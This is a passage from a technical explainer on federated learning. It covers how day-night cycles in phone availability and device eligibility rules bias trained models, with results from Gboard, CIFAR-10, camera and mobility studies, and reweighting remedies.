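This case is easy to solve. Averaging the model's values over a full day gives 5, and much smaller steps would keep the model near 5, although it would need more days to get there. But Eichner and colleagues proved that no method of producing a single model can avoid the slowdown on every problem.

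### The limit for a single model

Let $w_\star$ be the best model whose parameters, treated as a vector, have length at most $B$. If training draws examples at random from the whole day, ordinary gradient descent produces an averaged model $\bar{w}$ with an expected excess loss of

$$\mathbb{E}[F(\bar{w})] - F(w_\star) \le O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

With two or more blocks, there is always some convex problem on which the expected excess loss of the final model, $\hat{w}$, is

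$$\mathbb{E}[F(\hat{w})] - F(w_\star) \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{B}{K}\right)$$

The symbols $O$ and $\Omega$ mean "at most" and "at least", up to a constant factor. The second limit depends on the number of days, $K$, not on the number of steps in each day. It applies to any method that learns from the losses and gradients of examples as they arrive and returns a single model.

The proof uses a problem whose solution has many parts that training must discover in sequence. Daytime examples reveal every other part, and nighttime examples reveal the rest. Once training has found a part at night, it can't find the next one until daytime, however many more nighttime examples it processes, so it can find at most two parts per 24-hour day. If the examples came in random order, training could switch between the two kinds thousands of times a day.

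Dividing the second limit by the first gives a slowdown factor of $\sqrt{mn/K}$. Google's next-word model took roughly 1.2 million sequential steps over four or five days. With $K = 4$ and $mn = 300{,}000$, the factor is about 274.

That figure leaves out the constants, which make a large difference. In the paper's proofs, the lower limit is $B/(96K)$ and the upper limit for training without the slowdown is $\sqrt{2}\,B/\sqrt{T}$. With the same values for $K$ and $T$, the ratio is only about 2. The comparison is also rough because Gboard trained a neural network using federated averaging with hundreds of local steps, while the proof covers convex losses and one step at a time. The result shows that a daily cycle can cause serious harm, but not that it did so for Gboard.

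Training over more days lowers the limit. For example, the Japanese Gboard model trained for 38 days, which would make the limit almost ten times lower than with four days of training.

The harm also depends on how the blocks differ. Their order matters most when a good compromise exists but training has to alternate between blocks many times to find it. Order doesn't matter if the blocks all have the same data, and if they need completely different models, no single model will serve them well in any order.

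### A separate predictor for each block

Eichner and colleagues' remedy is to stop looking for a compromise. Training passes through the blocks as before, but the system builds a predictor for each block by averaging only the models from that block's hours:

$$\tilde{w}^{\,i} = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{k,i,j}$$

Here $w_{k,i,j}$ is the model at step $j$ of block $i$ on day $k$. In the two-group example, the night predictor is about 2 and the day predictor is about 8. Each has a loss of about 4 on its own group, compared with 25 for the best single value.

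For convex losses, the predictors' expected loss, averaged over all blocks, exceeds that of the best single model, $w_\star$, by at most a constant times $B/\sqrt{T}$. This is the same guarantee as for training in random order, and it doesn't get worse with more blocks. It holds because gradient descent adapts during training. Whatever order the examples come in, the model's total loss, measured on each example just before learning from it, is close to that of the best fixed model. Using each block's models only for that block preserves the benefit of this adaptation.

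The guarantee covers the average over blocks, so one block could do worse than it would with the best single model. A company could instead train an independent model for each block, but each would learn from only a fraction of the data. With six blocks, training would take six times as many steps to get the same guarantee. Independent models can be better when the blocks differ greatly, so Eichner and colleagues also give a method that trains both kinds and learns which to rely on for each block.

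They tested these ideas on 1.6 million Twitter posts, using a simple model that predicted whether a post was positive or negative. They divided the posts into six blocks by time of day and spread them over ten simulated days. To make the blocks differ, they removed posts until two-thirds of those in the midnight block were positive, compared with one-third in the noon block.

The single model quickly moved towards whichever balance it was last trained on. Block predictors from the same training run consistently did better, and matched or beat a model trained on shuffled posts. Independent models improved more slowly. The researchers used the latest model from each block as its predictor, instead of an average, because companies usually deploy the latest model.

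The test shows that the remedy can work when blocks differ in this way, but the researchers created most of the difference themselves. They also grouped posts by when people wrote them, whereas in federated learning the groups would depend on when people's phones could train.

### Choosing a predictor for each user

A system that uses block predictors has to assign each user to a block. The assignment should depend on when the user's device trains, not on when the user is typing. For example, a person in Chicago whose phone trains overnight should get the predictor for that block even when typing at noon.

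Eichner and colleagues suggest linking each client to the hours when it is available for training. A phone that is available in several blocks would have a probability for each. The phone could keep this record and choose a predictor itself, but it would then need access to all the predictors. Six copies of Gboard's 1.4-megabyte next-word model would take up 8.4 megabytes, which might matter on the cheapest phones.

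A phone that never trains has no such hours. The company could use its time zone instead and give a person in Chicago the predictor trained during the Chicago night. That predictor learns from people in the region whose phones qualify for training. It should work well for someone without Wi-Fi who types much like neighbours who have it, but the daytime predictor might be better for someone who types more like the owners of older phones that charge at midday. The company would have no training data from the phone to determine which predictor suits its owner. The mathematical guarantee doesn't help, since it covers only new examples from the distributions used in training.

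### Training many clients over fixed blocks

Eichner and colleagues analysed training on one example at a time. Ding, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Optimization over Block-Cyclic Data*, extended the approach to many clients that train in parallel and take several local steps per round. Their simpler method, MM-PSGD, trains one shared model and averages its versions within each block. A second method, MC-PSGD, also trains an independent model for each block. In every round, clients measure the loss of both models, and the server uses the better one to update the block's predictor. The researchers estimate that with five blocks, this takes about three times as much communication.

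They tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The photographs belonged to 100 simulated clients, and each block contained only some of the categories.

| Method | Accuracy with five blocks |
|---|---|
| FedAvg with blocks | Fluctuated between 56% and 59% |
| FedAvg with shuffled data | 62% |
| MM-PSGD and MC-PSGD | 65% |

The researchers tested each of the two new methods' predictors only on photographs from its own block, so it had fewer categories to tell apart. This gave the methods an advantage over FedAvg with shuffled data that was unrelated to the order of training. Having fewer categories probably also explains why MM-PSGD's accuracy rose from 63% with two blocks to 67% with ten. FedAvg's accuracy peaked at 61% with two blocks and fluctuated between 53% and 57% with ten. The results depend on the system always picking the right predictor,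 which would be harder with real users.

### Gradual shifts between day and night

Real populations don't change all at once every four hours. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Diurnal or Nocturnal?*, instead treat the available clients as a mixture of a daytime group and a nighttime group whose proportions change gradually. If $\lambda(t)$ is the daytime group's share at time $t$, the data in training follow

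$$P_t = \lambda(t)\,P_{\text{day}} + \bigl(1-\lambda(t)\bigr)\,P_{\text{night}}$$

The researchers found that this pattern matched observations from working federated learning systems better than fixed blocks did.

Zhu and colleagues' method trains a network with small specialised branches, together with a clustering model that assigns each client to a branch. The time of day provides an initial estimate of which group a client belongs to. For example, if most clients at 2 a.m. are from the nighttime group, the method initially treats a client connecting then as part of that group, but the client's data can outweigh this estimate. They report that the method significantly improved the final model in tests with handwritten characters, photographs and next-word prediction on Stack Overflow posts.

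The assignment doesn't depend on time alone, so the method might also be able to choose a branch for a phone that never trains. But every branch would have learned only from other people's phones.

### One model for everyone

Crawshaw and Liu (2024), in *Federated Learning under Periodic Client Participation and Heterogeneous Data*, return to the goal of a single model, which avoids the problem of assigning users to groups. Their method, Amplified SCAFFOLD, builds on an earlier algorithm, SCAFFOLD, that corrects for differences between clients. The system keeps an estimate $G_i$ of the gradient on client $i$'s data and an average $G$ of these estimates over all clients. When a client computes a gradient $g_i$, it takes the step

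$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(g_i - G_i + G)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Subtracting $G_i$ removes most of what is peculiar to that client, and adding $G$ brings in the direction that suits clients on average. During the night block, the model can therefore still move in a direction that takes daytime phones into account.

Ordinary SCAFFOLD updates a client's estimate whenever that client takes part, so some estimates can be consistently less accurate than others. Amplified SCAFFOLD updates the estimates only after every group has had its turn. It then also takes an enlarged step in the direction of the combined change over the cycle.

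Crawshaw and Liu proved that the method needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to bring the gradient down to size $\epsilon$. The best earlier method needed a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, which also grew with the differences between clients. Halving $\epsilon$ thus takes four times as many rounds instead of sixteen. The proof doesn't require convex losses. It is consistent with Eichner and colleagues' limit, because a more accurate model still requires more cycles.

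The main experiments divided 250 simulated clients into five groups that took turns training, with ten clients in each round. Amplified SCAFFOLD performed best in every setting. On pictures of clothing, its accuracy fell from 84.6% when clients had similar data to 84.45% when their data were extremely different, a smaller drop than the other methods had. On an artificial problem with four parameters, it reached a target loss in 800 rounds, compared with 1,900 for SCAFFOLD and 4,800 for FedAvg.

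The cycles in the image experiments had far fewer rounds than a day of training on phones can have. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, each group was active for 10 rounds at a time and a cycle took 50 rounds, so the 12,000 rounds of training made up 240 cycles. If each cycle were a day, training would take eight months. Gboard's next-word model trained for less than a week, with at least 600 rounds a day, which gives each group many more rounds in a row to shift the model toward its own data. The Japanese Gboard model, with about 79 rounds a day, was closer to the simulation.

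Crawshaw and Liu also tested a less regular cycle on the same photographs. Each client in the active group had an 80% chance of being available, and every other client had a 5% chance. On average, 40 of the 50 active clients and 10 of the 200 others were available, so about a fifth of the available clients came from outside the active group. Amplified SCAFFOLD again did best, followed closely by FedAdam, while FedAvg was among the methods that did much worse.

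Although the timing was unreliable in this test, every client was available equally often, for an average of 20% of the time over a full cycle. The method's guarantee requires clients to participate equally over periods whose length the engineers know. Crawshaw and Liu acknowledge that this condition may not hold in practice. It did not hold in the smartphone records that Behfar and Mortier studied, where some phones were available far more often than others.

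### How realistic the cycles are

None of these experiments used records of when real phones were available.

| Source | What a user receives | How the experiment created the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Eichner and colleagues | Predictor for the user's block | Grouped posts by time of day and changed the share of positive ones |
| Ding and colleagues | Predictor for the user's block | Put different categories of photograph in each block |
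| Zhu and colleagues | Branch for the user's group | Mixed daytime and nighttime groups gradually |
| Crawshaw and Liu | The same model as everyone else | Made groups of simulated clients take turns |

Researchers still use fixed cycles. *Communication-Efficient Federated AUC Maximization with Cyclic Client Participation* (2026) has clients join in a fixed, repeating order, and cites time zones and charging habits as reasons. But according to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), strict cycles are impossible in federated learning because outside factors determine when clients are available. A server can't require a phone to connect during one narrow period. The waiting periods described earlier are more practical because they don't set an exact time.

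*Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that fixed groups can also lead to missed updates and less varied data when clients drop out or their availability changes. The hours when a phone is available can shift when its owner starts a night job or travels abroad, and *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) treats a regular cycle as one special case of availability that changes over time.

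## Measured losses in performance

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated clients, and the researchers chose which clients would be missing and what data they would hold. There is much less evidence on how much worse a model serves real people when others supplied its training data. Meta's Papaya experiment provides some by comparing training methods on real phones. Google has published a comparison of a model's expected and actual results, and other researchers have measured differences using handwriting, photographs and records of people's movements. The average drop in performance in these studies is often small, but some groups can lose much more, and the usual way of testing a federated model can miss this.

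### Gboard's search suggestions

Google used a federated model to filter search suggestions in its Gboard keyboard. An older model, trained on a server, proposed a search when someone typed a phrase such as "Let's eat at Charlie's". The federated model then estimated the chance that the person would tap the suggestion, and the keyboard hid suggestions that scored below a threshold.

Yang, Andrew and colleagues judged the filter by three numbers. Retained impressions are the share of the older model's suggestions that the keyboard still shows, and retained clicks are the share of clicks that remain. The change in the click rate, meaning the share of displayed suggestions that people tap, follows from these two:

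$$\text{change in click rate} = \frac{\text{retained clicks}}{\text{retained impressions}} - 1$$

For example, a filter that shows 75.60% of the suggestions and keeps 88.76% of the clicks raises the click rate by 17.4%.

During training, Google sent the current model to phones, which scored it on their records of past suggestions and clicks. The results were as expected. Google then released the model to users and measured the same quantities again.

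| | Looser threshold, expected | Looser threshold, live | Stricter threshold, expected | Stricter threshold, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in click rate | +17.40% | +14.52% | +42.19% | +33.95% |
| Retained impressions | 75.60% | 67.33% | 28.45% | 24.18% |
| Retained clicks | 88.76% | 77.11% | 40.45% | 32.39% |

The live model delivered 83% of the expected improvement in click rate at the looser threshold and 80% at the stricter one. Yang, Andrew and colleagues describe this as a slight drop. The loss of clicks looks more serious, because at the looser threshold Google lost about 23 of every 100 clicks because of the filter, when it had expected to lose 11.

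The click rates also understate the shortfall, because the live keyboard showed fewer suggestions than expected. Hiding more suggestions should raise the click rate, since the filter removes the least promising ones first. Suppose Google had applied the stricter threshold to a random 18% of suggestions on the test phones and the looser threshold to the rest. The phones would have shown 67.33% of suggestions, as in live use, and kept about 80.3% of clicks, so the click rate would have risen by 19.2%. The live increase was 14.52%, so a threshold that was too strict for live users can't explain the whole difference.

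Yang, Andrew and colleagues offered several explanations. Three of them involved the rules on which phones could train the model. Phones had to be charging and on an unmetered network, and they needed 2 gigabytes of memory to train the model but not to use it. A training round could also close when 80% of its phones had reported, which favoured expensive phones with stable connections.

The researchers also considered whether the same phones had both trained and tested the model, which would have made the expected results too good. They dismissed this explanation because they estimated the overlap at less than 0.1%. Finally, users' behaviour may have changed between training and release.

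The researchers did not isolate the effect of any of these causes, and there may be another that they don't mention. The filter's inputs included how many suggestions a person had seen and tapped in the past. Once the filter was running, people saw fewer suggestions, so these inputs may have differed from those in the training data. That could have made the model less accurate even if every phone had trained equally.

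Google could have narrowed down the causes by comparing live results from phones that met the training conditions with results from phones that didn't. If the shortfall had appeared mainly on phones that could never train, unequal participation would be the likely cause. If it had been just as large on eligible phones, something else would probably be the cause.

Later versions did much better. The third raised the live click rate by 51.49% while keeping 82.01% of clicks. Google had trained it for longer on more people's data, tuned it better and added a network that processed the typed text. The gain from these changes was far larger than the original shortfall. But the paper gives no expected figures for the later versions, so it is unclear whether the gap between expected and live results narrowed.

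### The participation gap

A model can do worse for new people simply because it has never learned from their data. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, separated this effect from the more familiar problem of a model doing worse on new examples. They defined two gaps:

$$\text{out-of-sample gap} = F_{\text{seen clients, new data}} - F_{\text{seen clients, training data}}$$

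$$\text{participation gap} = F_{\text{unseen clients}} - F_{\text{seen clients, new data}}$$

Each $F$ is the model's average loss on the data named in the subscript. The out-of-sample gap is the difference in loss between new messages from people who took part in training and the messages the model learned from. The participation gap is the difference in loss between messages from people who took no part in training and new messages from people who did.

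To measure both gaps, the researchers split the data into three parts. They excluded some clients, for example 20%, from training. They also set aside some of each remaining client's examples, again perhaps 20%, and trained on the rest. Earlier studies had usually set aside only whole clients, in which case a drop in accuracy could come from either gap, or only some of each client's examples, which left no unseen clients to test.

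The table shows accuracy after federated training on six tasks. The last column is the participation gap in percentage points of accuracy.

| Task | Training data | New data, seen clients | Unseen clients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 |
| Handwritten digits and letters | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 0.9 |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 1.7 |
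| Photographs, 100 categories | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 3.0 |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 58.8% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.3 |
| Next word on Stack Overflow | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.3 |

The participation gap was smaller than the out-of-sample gap in every task except handwritten digits. A gap of less than a percentage point can still matter when a model is very accurate. For handwritten digits, for example, the error rate was 0.4% for seen clients and 1.1% for unseen ones.

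Ordinary training on pooled data produced similar participation gaps, from 0.4 to 4.3 points, so the gap comes mainly from differences between people, not from the federated method. Very low accuracy was also more common among unseen clients, so averages hide some of the harm. On the two text tasks, the gap grew as training continued, a sign that the model was fitting the participants too closely.

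Training on more clients improved accuracy for unseen clients and tended to narrow the gap. In one test with handwritten digits, a larger and more varied group of clients helped even when the total number of examples stayed the same. Training on 80% of clients, with 8 examples each, produced a better model for both seen and unseen clients than training on 5% of clients, with 128 examples each. For a keyboard, this suggests that a few messages from a new user can improve the model more than many extra messages from someone who already takes part.

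### Why artificial clients can hide the gap

Many collections of images don't record who made each one, so researchers have to divide them among artificial clients. A common method gives each client a different mix of labels. In a set of handwritten digits, one client might have mostly 3s and 6s, and another mostly 1s and 8s. But every client's 6s come at random from the same pool, so they are in many people's handwriting.

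Yuan and colleagues found a clear participation gap when each client was a real writer, but hardly any when they divided the same handwritten digits among artificial clients by label. The gap nearly disappeared even though the artificial clients differed more from each other in their mix of digits. When digits are divided by label, an unseen client has different proportions of digits but no unfamiliar style of writing, so a model trained on the other clients does almost as well on it.

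The researchers instead build each client from examples that resemble each other. First, a neural network trained on other data helps sort the images within each label into groups of similar images. An algorithm then matches groups across labels, so that one client might get 3s and 6s in a similar style. Clients built this way showed a participation gap on both collections of photographs. The table reports these results for photographs, so the exact sizes of those gaps depend partly on how the method grouped the images.

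Several simulations described earlier also gave each client only certain categories of photograph. They can show what happens when a whole category is rare in training, but they provide little evidence about users whose examples of the same categories look different, such as people with unusual handwriting.

### Why random held-out clients don't reveal eligibility bias

Yuan and colleagues chose the unseen clients at random, so the participation gap measures how well a model works for new people of the same kinds as the participants. It doesn't measure the effect of rules that keep particular kinds of people out. As more clients take part, the participants come to resemble the whole population they came from and the gap tends to shrink, but eligibility rules can exclude the same people no matter how many others take part.

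In the earlier example with newer and older phones, the phones in training had an average loss of 3.84, while the average over all users was 18.56. If the company had set aside a random tenth of the phones that connected for training and tested the model on those, the loss would also have been about 3.84, because they would have had the same mix of newer and older phones. The company would have measured a participation gap of almost zero, even though the model performed badly for the average user.

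*Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) divides the problem into two stages. First, device requirements, software requirements and consent determine which clients a company can ever reach, and Morishita calls the resulting distortion "enrollment bias". Battery state, network access and local time then determine which enrolled clients take part in each round. Morishita argues that researchers have paid far less attention to the first stage. A random sample of enrolled phones can't reveal enrollment bias, because the people it affects aren't in the sample.

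Mathematical results on the participation gap have the same limit. Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, imagine that clients come in pairs and that a coin toss decides which member of each pair trains. They then ask how much the finished model reveals about each toss. If $K$ clients train and the loss is always between 0 and 1, the size of the expected participation gap is at most

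$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\sqrt{2 I_i}$$

where $I_i$ is the information the model carries about toss $i$, given the data of both clients in the pair. If the model reveals nothing about who trained, the gap is zero. Privacy methods that hide who took part therefore also limit the gap. With a fixed level of one such protection, differential privacy, the limit halves when four times as many clients train.

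The bound depends on clients being independent draws from one population. A rule that phones must have 2 gigabytes of memory selects clients by their hardware, not at random. A model could keep every participant's identity secret and still work badly on the excluded phones.

### How a phone's camera changes the data

When a company excludes some phones from training, it may lose both users with particular habits and the distinct images their phones record. Two people who photograph the same dog with different phones get different images. The lens and sensor affect what the phone captures. Its software then builds a colour picture, removes noise, corrects the colours for the lighting, adjusts brightness and contrast, and compresses the file. These steps vary between manufacturers and models.

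In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with nine phones, three each from Samsung, LG and Google. They put each phone on a tripod in a dark room and photographed pictures on a monitor from 12 categories, including ambulances, orangutans and French loaves. Because the phones photographed the same pictures under the same conditions, differences in the results came from the phones and not from their owners.

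In one test, the researchers trained a model on photographs from a single type of phone and tested it on photographs from the others. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.4% from its level on the training phone. The drop was 1.0% when a model trained on Pixel 2 photographs was tested on those from the Pixel 5, which has similar hardware and software. It was 50.7% when a model trained on Galaxy S9 photographs was tested on those from the Galaxy S22.

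The researchers repeated the test with unprocessed sensor data. The average drop was between 32% and 56%, depending on the phone, so the phones' software had made their images more alike. But differences in that software can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained a model on fully processed images and tested it on images without colour correction, accuracy fell by 56.0%. Leaving out the tone adjustment reduced it by 49.2%.

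A more realistic test trained one federated model on all nine device types, in proportions that reflected their market shares. The Galaxy S6 and S9 made up 65% of the clients. Accuracy on the seven less common types was 3.2% to 16.9% lower than on these two.

The Galaxy S22 had the third-largest share, at 12%, but the lowest accuracy, so rarity was not the only cause. Models trained on any other single type of device had also done badly on it, so its images were probably unusual in ways that a 12% share wasn't enough to offset.

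The researchers also excluded each type of phone from training in turn. Accuracy on the Galaxy S9 fell when its images were left out. Accuracy on three older phones, the Galaxy S6, Nexus 5X and LG G4, tended to rise when theirs were left out. Kim and colleagues note that these phones have lower resolution and simpler processing. Excluding old phones therefore doesn't always make a model worse for their owners. But in this test, every phone photographed the same subjects. Real owners of old phones might also photograph different things, and excluding their phones would then remove those examples from training too.

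HeteroSwitch is the researchers' method for reducing these differences. During training, it makes random changes to colour and tone on clients whose data the model already fits well. It can also average successive versions of those clients' local models. Accuracy on the worst-served type of phone rose from 61.2% to 64.7%, and average accuracy from 64.0% to 67.4%.

The gain was much smaller on FLAIR, a collection of photographs taken with more than a thousand types of device. The method reduced the variance in precision between device types by 6.3%, which still left a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points around an average of 48%. Some of that spread probably comes from what people chose to photograph, or from small numbers of photographs from some devices, rather than from the hardware.

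Kim and colleagues also trained a model to calculate heart rate from electrical recordings of the heart made with four types of sensor. Its estimates for the same person differed between sensors by an average of 31.8%. HeteroSwitch, using random filtering instead of changes to colour and tone, reduced the difference to 18.3%.

### Phone tiers and people's movements

A phone's model can also be related to its data because people who buy expensive phones may live differently from people who buy cheap ones. Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, studied this using a large mobile operator's records of 53,253 phones of 178 models in a European capital over two weeks in July and August 2024. The records showed which parts of the network each phone had connected to, and so roughly where it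 had been.

The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the phone models into three tiers by age, price and computing power. A typical high-tier phone was 21 months old, compared with 51 months for a typical low-tier phone. It cost about six times as much and scored about four times as high on a speed test.

| Tier | Capital, 2024 | Whole country, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 48.5% | 16.2% |
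| Middle | 29.4% | 43.2% |
| Low | 22.1% | 40.6% |

A company that tested a model only in the capital would see far fewer low-tier phones than it would expect from the national figures. But the two columns come from different years as well as different places, and the researchers reran the clustering for the national data, which moved the boundaries between tiers. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to wealth in the capital. It also gives little support to the paper's claim that tier shares were stable between 2022 and 2024.

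Owners of high-tier phones moved around more. To gauge how varied their movements were, the researchers measured how evenly people divided their time among places. They also measured how far people ranged from the centre of their activity. They ranked phone models by each measure and by a combined score for age, price and speed. The score ranking correlated strongly with both movement rankings, at 0.76 and 0.77. These correlations compare typical values for whole models, so they don't mean that a phone's tier predicts an individual owner's movements nearly as well.

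On Sundays, the measures fell from their weekly peak by 13% to 17% for high-tier phones and by up to 22% to 30% for the other tiers. Low-tier phones were slightly more common in deprived areas, so the link between tier and movement may partly reflect income.

The study may have excluded some of the people who moved least. It included only phones with at least 120 records and 10 active days, and each record required a change of location or connection. Low-tier phones produced fewer location records, so this rule could have excluded more of them than of other phones.

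### Changing the mix of tiers

Zanella and colleagues then used the records to train models that predicted where a person would go next. They divided the phones among three simulated silos. Each silo pooled the data from many phones and trained its own copy of the model, and a server averaged the three copies over ten rounds. In the baseline, every silo had the natural mix of tiers.

To judge fairness, the researchers ranked all the prediction errors and calculated how much of the variation the phone's tier explained. If tier explains nothing, the model's errors follow the same pattern in each tier. The last column of the table shows how much this measure changed from the baseline, and a positive number means a smaller disparity.

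| Training | Mean error | Median error | Change in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix (baseline) | 737 m | 308 m | n/a |
| Without low-tier phones | 738 m | 314 m | −16.23% |
| Equal shares of each tier | 731 m | 313 m | +34.49% |
| One tier per silo | 753 m | 338 m | −36.99% |

Excluding low-tier phones raised the mean error by less than half a metre, or 0.05%, but increased the disparity between tiers by 16%. An engineer who looked only at the mean would have concluded the exclusion was harmless.

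Giving every silo equal shares of the three tiers reduced the disparity by 34.49%. It lowered the mean error slightly and raised the median by 1.6%, so it had little effect on overall accuracy. Giving each tier its own silo increased the disparity and made predictions worse on average, although all three tiers took part. How a system groups its clients can therefore matter, as well as which clients it includes.

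FedProx, a version of FedAvg that discourages local models from moving far from the shared one, reduced the disparity by 21.46% with the natural mix and no information about tiers. Excluding low-tier phones from FedProx training made the disparity about 22% larger than with the natural mix, though still 4% smaller than in the baseline.

The fairness measure shows that errors differ between tiers but not which tier has the larger errors. Earlier research found that people with varied movements are harder to predict, so the owners of expensive phones could have had larger errors even though they supplied most of the data. The disparity can also shrink because predictions get worse for the best-served group. A 34% improvement in fairness therefore doesn't mean that predictions for owners of cheap phones improved by 34%.

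The simulation also left out battery levels, network access and other conditions that determine which phones can train. The researchers chose three large silos so that they could study differences in data separately from these conditions. Their results show how the mix of phones can affect a model, but not how unequal the mix would be in a working system that trains on individual phones.

### Excluding low-end phones from recommendation systems

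People who use a recommendation system on different phones may also want different products. In *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning*, Maeng, Lu and colleagues (2022) challenged the common assumption that a device's capabilities are unrelated to its owner's data. Zanella and colleagues cite this work as evidence that excluding low-tier phones can make a model significantly less fair, and they found the same for predictions of people's movements.

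The harm probably depends on the kind of data. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, models often did better on photographs from older phones when those phones were missing from training. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to recognise an ambulance in a poor photograph from other people's better photographs of ambulances. But if owners of cheap phones want different products than other people do, a recommendation model can't learn their preferences from anyone else.

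A company can't assume that the performance loss it measured in one product will be similar in another. It has to test each model on the people who will use it, including those whose phones couldn't take part in training.

### Tests that repeat the selection

In Google's original system, the server sends out evaluation tasks in the same way as training tasks. Bonawitz and colleagues describe phones that are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi scoring a model on data that it was not trained on. An owner whose phone never meets all three conditions at once is therefore missing from both the training and the test. This is also a reason to doubt the expected results for Gboard's search suggestions, which came from phones that met the conditions.

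Besides averages, the system can collect approximate percentiles across the phones in a round, so engineers can see whether the model works badly on some of them. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting such distributions for both participating and non-participating clients. Percentiles from eligible phones don't measure how well the model works on phones that can't take part.

In *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025) simulated small groups of organisations, usually with four members, training an image model together. In most of the experiments, the member with the most data took part in only 2 of the 20 rounds. The researchers then scored the model both with and without that member's data.

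When the members had very different data, leaving the missing member out of the test made the model look better than it was, because the test then didn't measure the harm caused by that member's absence from training. The researchers could calculate the true result because they controlled all the data, but a company usually can't see the data on phones that don't take part.

Biased tests can also change the model itself. Before a full training run, engineers usually try several settings, such as the size of each training step, and keep those that give the best test results. Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* that the phones used in these tests also have to be idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. Engineers may therefore choose settings that suit the phones that take part most often.

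The researchers simulated this choice on two image tasks and two text tasks. When they tested 16 combinations of settings on very few clients, they often picked a poor one, which raised the model's median error by up to 8% on one image task and up to 2% on the others. Testing on about 100 randomly chosen clients gave results close to those from testing on all clients.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if it favours certain clients. Kuo and colleagues made clients more likely to take part in the tests if the model did well on them. On one image task and on posts from Reddit, the more the sample favoured these clients, the worse the chosen settings were for the whole population. In both tasks, many combinations of settings worked extremely well for a few clients but poorly overall, so it was easy to choose a bad one. Unequal participation could therefore harm a model through both its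 training data and the choice of settings.

A company can reduce this problem by setting looser device requirements for testing than for training. A phone with too little memory to train a model may still be able to test a finished one on its owner's data. The phone would still need suitable data, and possibly some battery power and a network connection.

### What a live test covers and what it can hide

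Companies usually make the final decision with a live A/B test, which gives the new model to one random group of users and the old model to another. The test can include people who have cheap phones, no Wi-Fi or old software, as long as they can receive the model. It also measures how people use the model, such as which suggestions they tap.

Yang, Andrew and colleagues reported a shortfall in the performance of Gboard's search suggestions and named the rules for taking part in training as a possible cause. A few months later, in 2019, Bonawitz and colleagues had not yet seen any harm from unequal participation in practice, but they called for measurements across more applications.

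The two accounts are compatible because they use different standards. The search suggestion model raised the click rate compared with the older system, but did less well than Google had expected from tests on eligible phones. A live test can show that a model is an improvement without showing how much better it would have been if everyone had taken part equally in training. Measuring that loss directly would require training another model on data from representative users, which the company may be unable to obtain.

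An improved average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a new keyboard model raises the share of words it predicts correctly by 0.5 percentage points for 95% of users but lowers it by 3 points for the other 5%, whose phones have too little memory to train. If users in both groups type the same amount, the average rises by 0.325 points, so a company that looked only at the average would release the model.

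The choice of measure can make the harm harder to see. A click rate is averaged over suggestions, so people who see many suggestions influence it more than people who see few. If the new model serves some people so badly that they turn suggestions off, they stop contributing to the click rate. A company can detect this by also recording how many people in each group keep using the feature.

Separate results for different groups would reveal the harm in the keyboard example. Memory, phone model, operating system and country are useful categories because they are closely linked to the rules for training, and a company can often record them without reading what people type. But to measure an effect on 5% of users as precisely as an effect on everyone, a test needs about 20 times as many people, assuming that results vary equally in both groups.

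Some groups are also hard to identify from the phone. Speakers of a regional dialect may have the same phones and language settings as their neighbours, so results broken down by phone model could look normal even if the keyboard keeps wrongly correcting their words.

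## Reweighting contributions to match the users

If one kind of phone trains six times as often as another, a company can make each of its updates count a sixth as much. Survey researchers correct for uneven response rates in a similar way. The correction is simple when the company knows how likely each phone is to take part, but federated systems usually have to estimate this. Reweighting also can't add data from phones that never train.

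### Inverse-probability weights

Let $\Delta_i$ be the change to the model that client $i$ would return in a round, and let $a_i$ be the weight the server gives it. The client is among the round's participants, $S_t$, with probability $p_i$, so the expected total of the weighted changes is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in S_t} a_i \Delta_i\right] = \sum_i p_i\, a_i\, \Delta_i$$

A company that wants each client to count in proportion to its share of the use, $u_i$, needs this total to equal $\sum_i u_i \Delta_i$. It can achieve that by setting

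$$a_i = \frac{u_i}{p_i}$$

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The factor $a_i$ is an importance weight, which scales a contribution so that the weighted training population matches the deployment population.

In the earlier two-group example, newer phones participate with probability 0.30 and older ones with probability 0.05, so their weights are proportional to 1/0.30 ≈ 3.33 and 1/0.05 = 20. An average round has 2,400 newer phones, which now count as 8,000, and 100 older phones, which count as 2,000. This restores the 80/20 mix among users, so training approaches $w = 2.0$, the best model for all users, instead of $w = 0.4$.

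The weighting has to divide each client's contribution by its probability of taking part. In their 2025 paper, Rahimi and Kalogerias found that plain averaging outperformed a "weighted" version of FedAvg that used known participation rates. This is not evidence against inverse-probability weighting, because that version multiplied each client's model by its participation weight, so rare clients counted even less. In the two-group example, the same rule would cut the older phones' influence from 4% to about 0.7%.

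### The cost in noise

Weighting makes the model depend heavily on a few phones. Suppose a round includes 24 newer phones and one older phone, and weighting gives the older phone 20% of the influence. If its owner types unusually, the round's update to the model will shift toward that person's habits.

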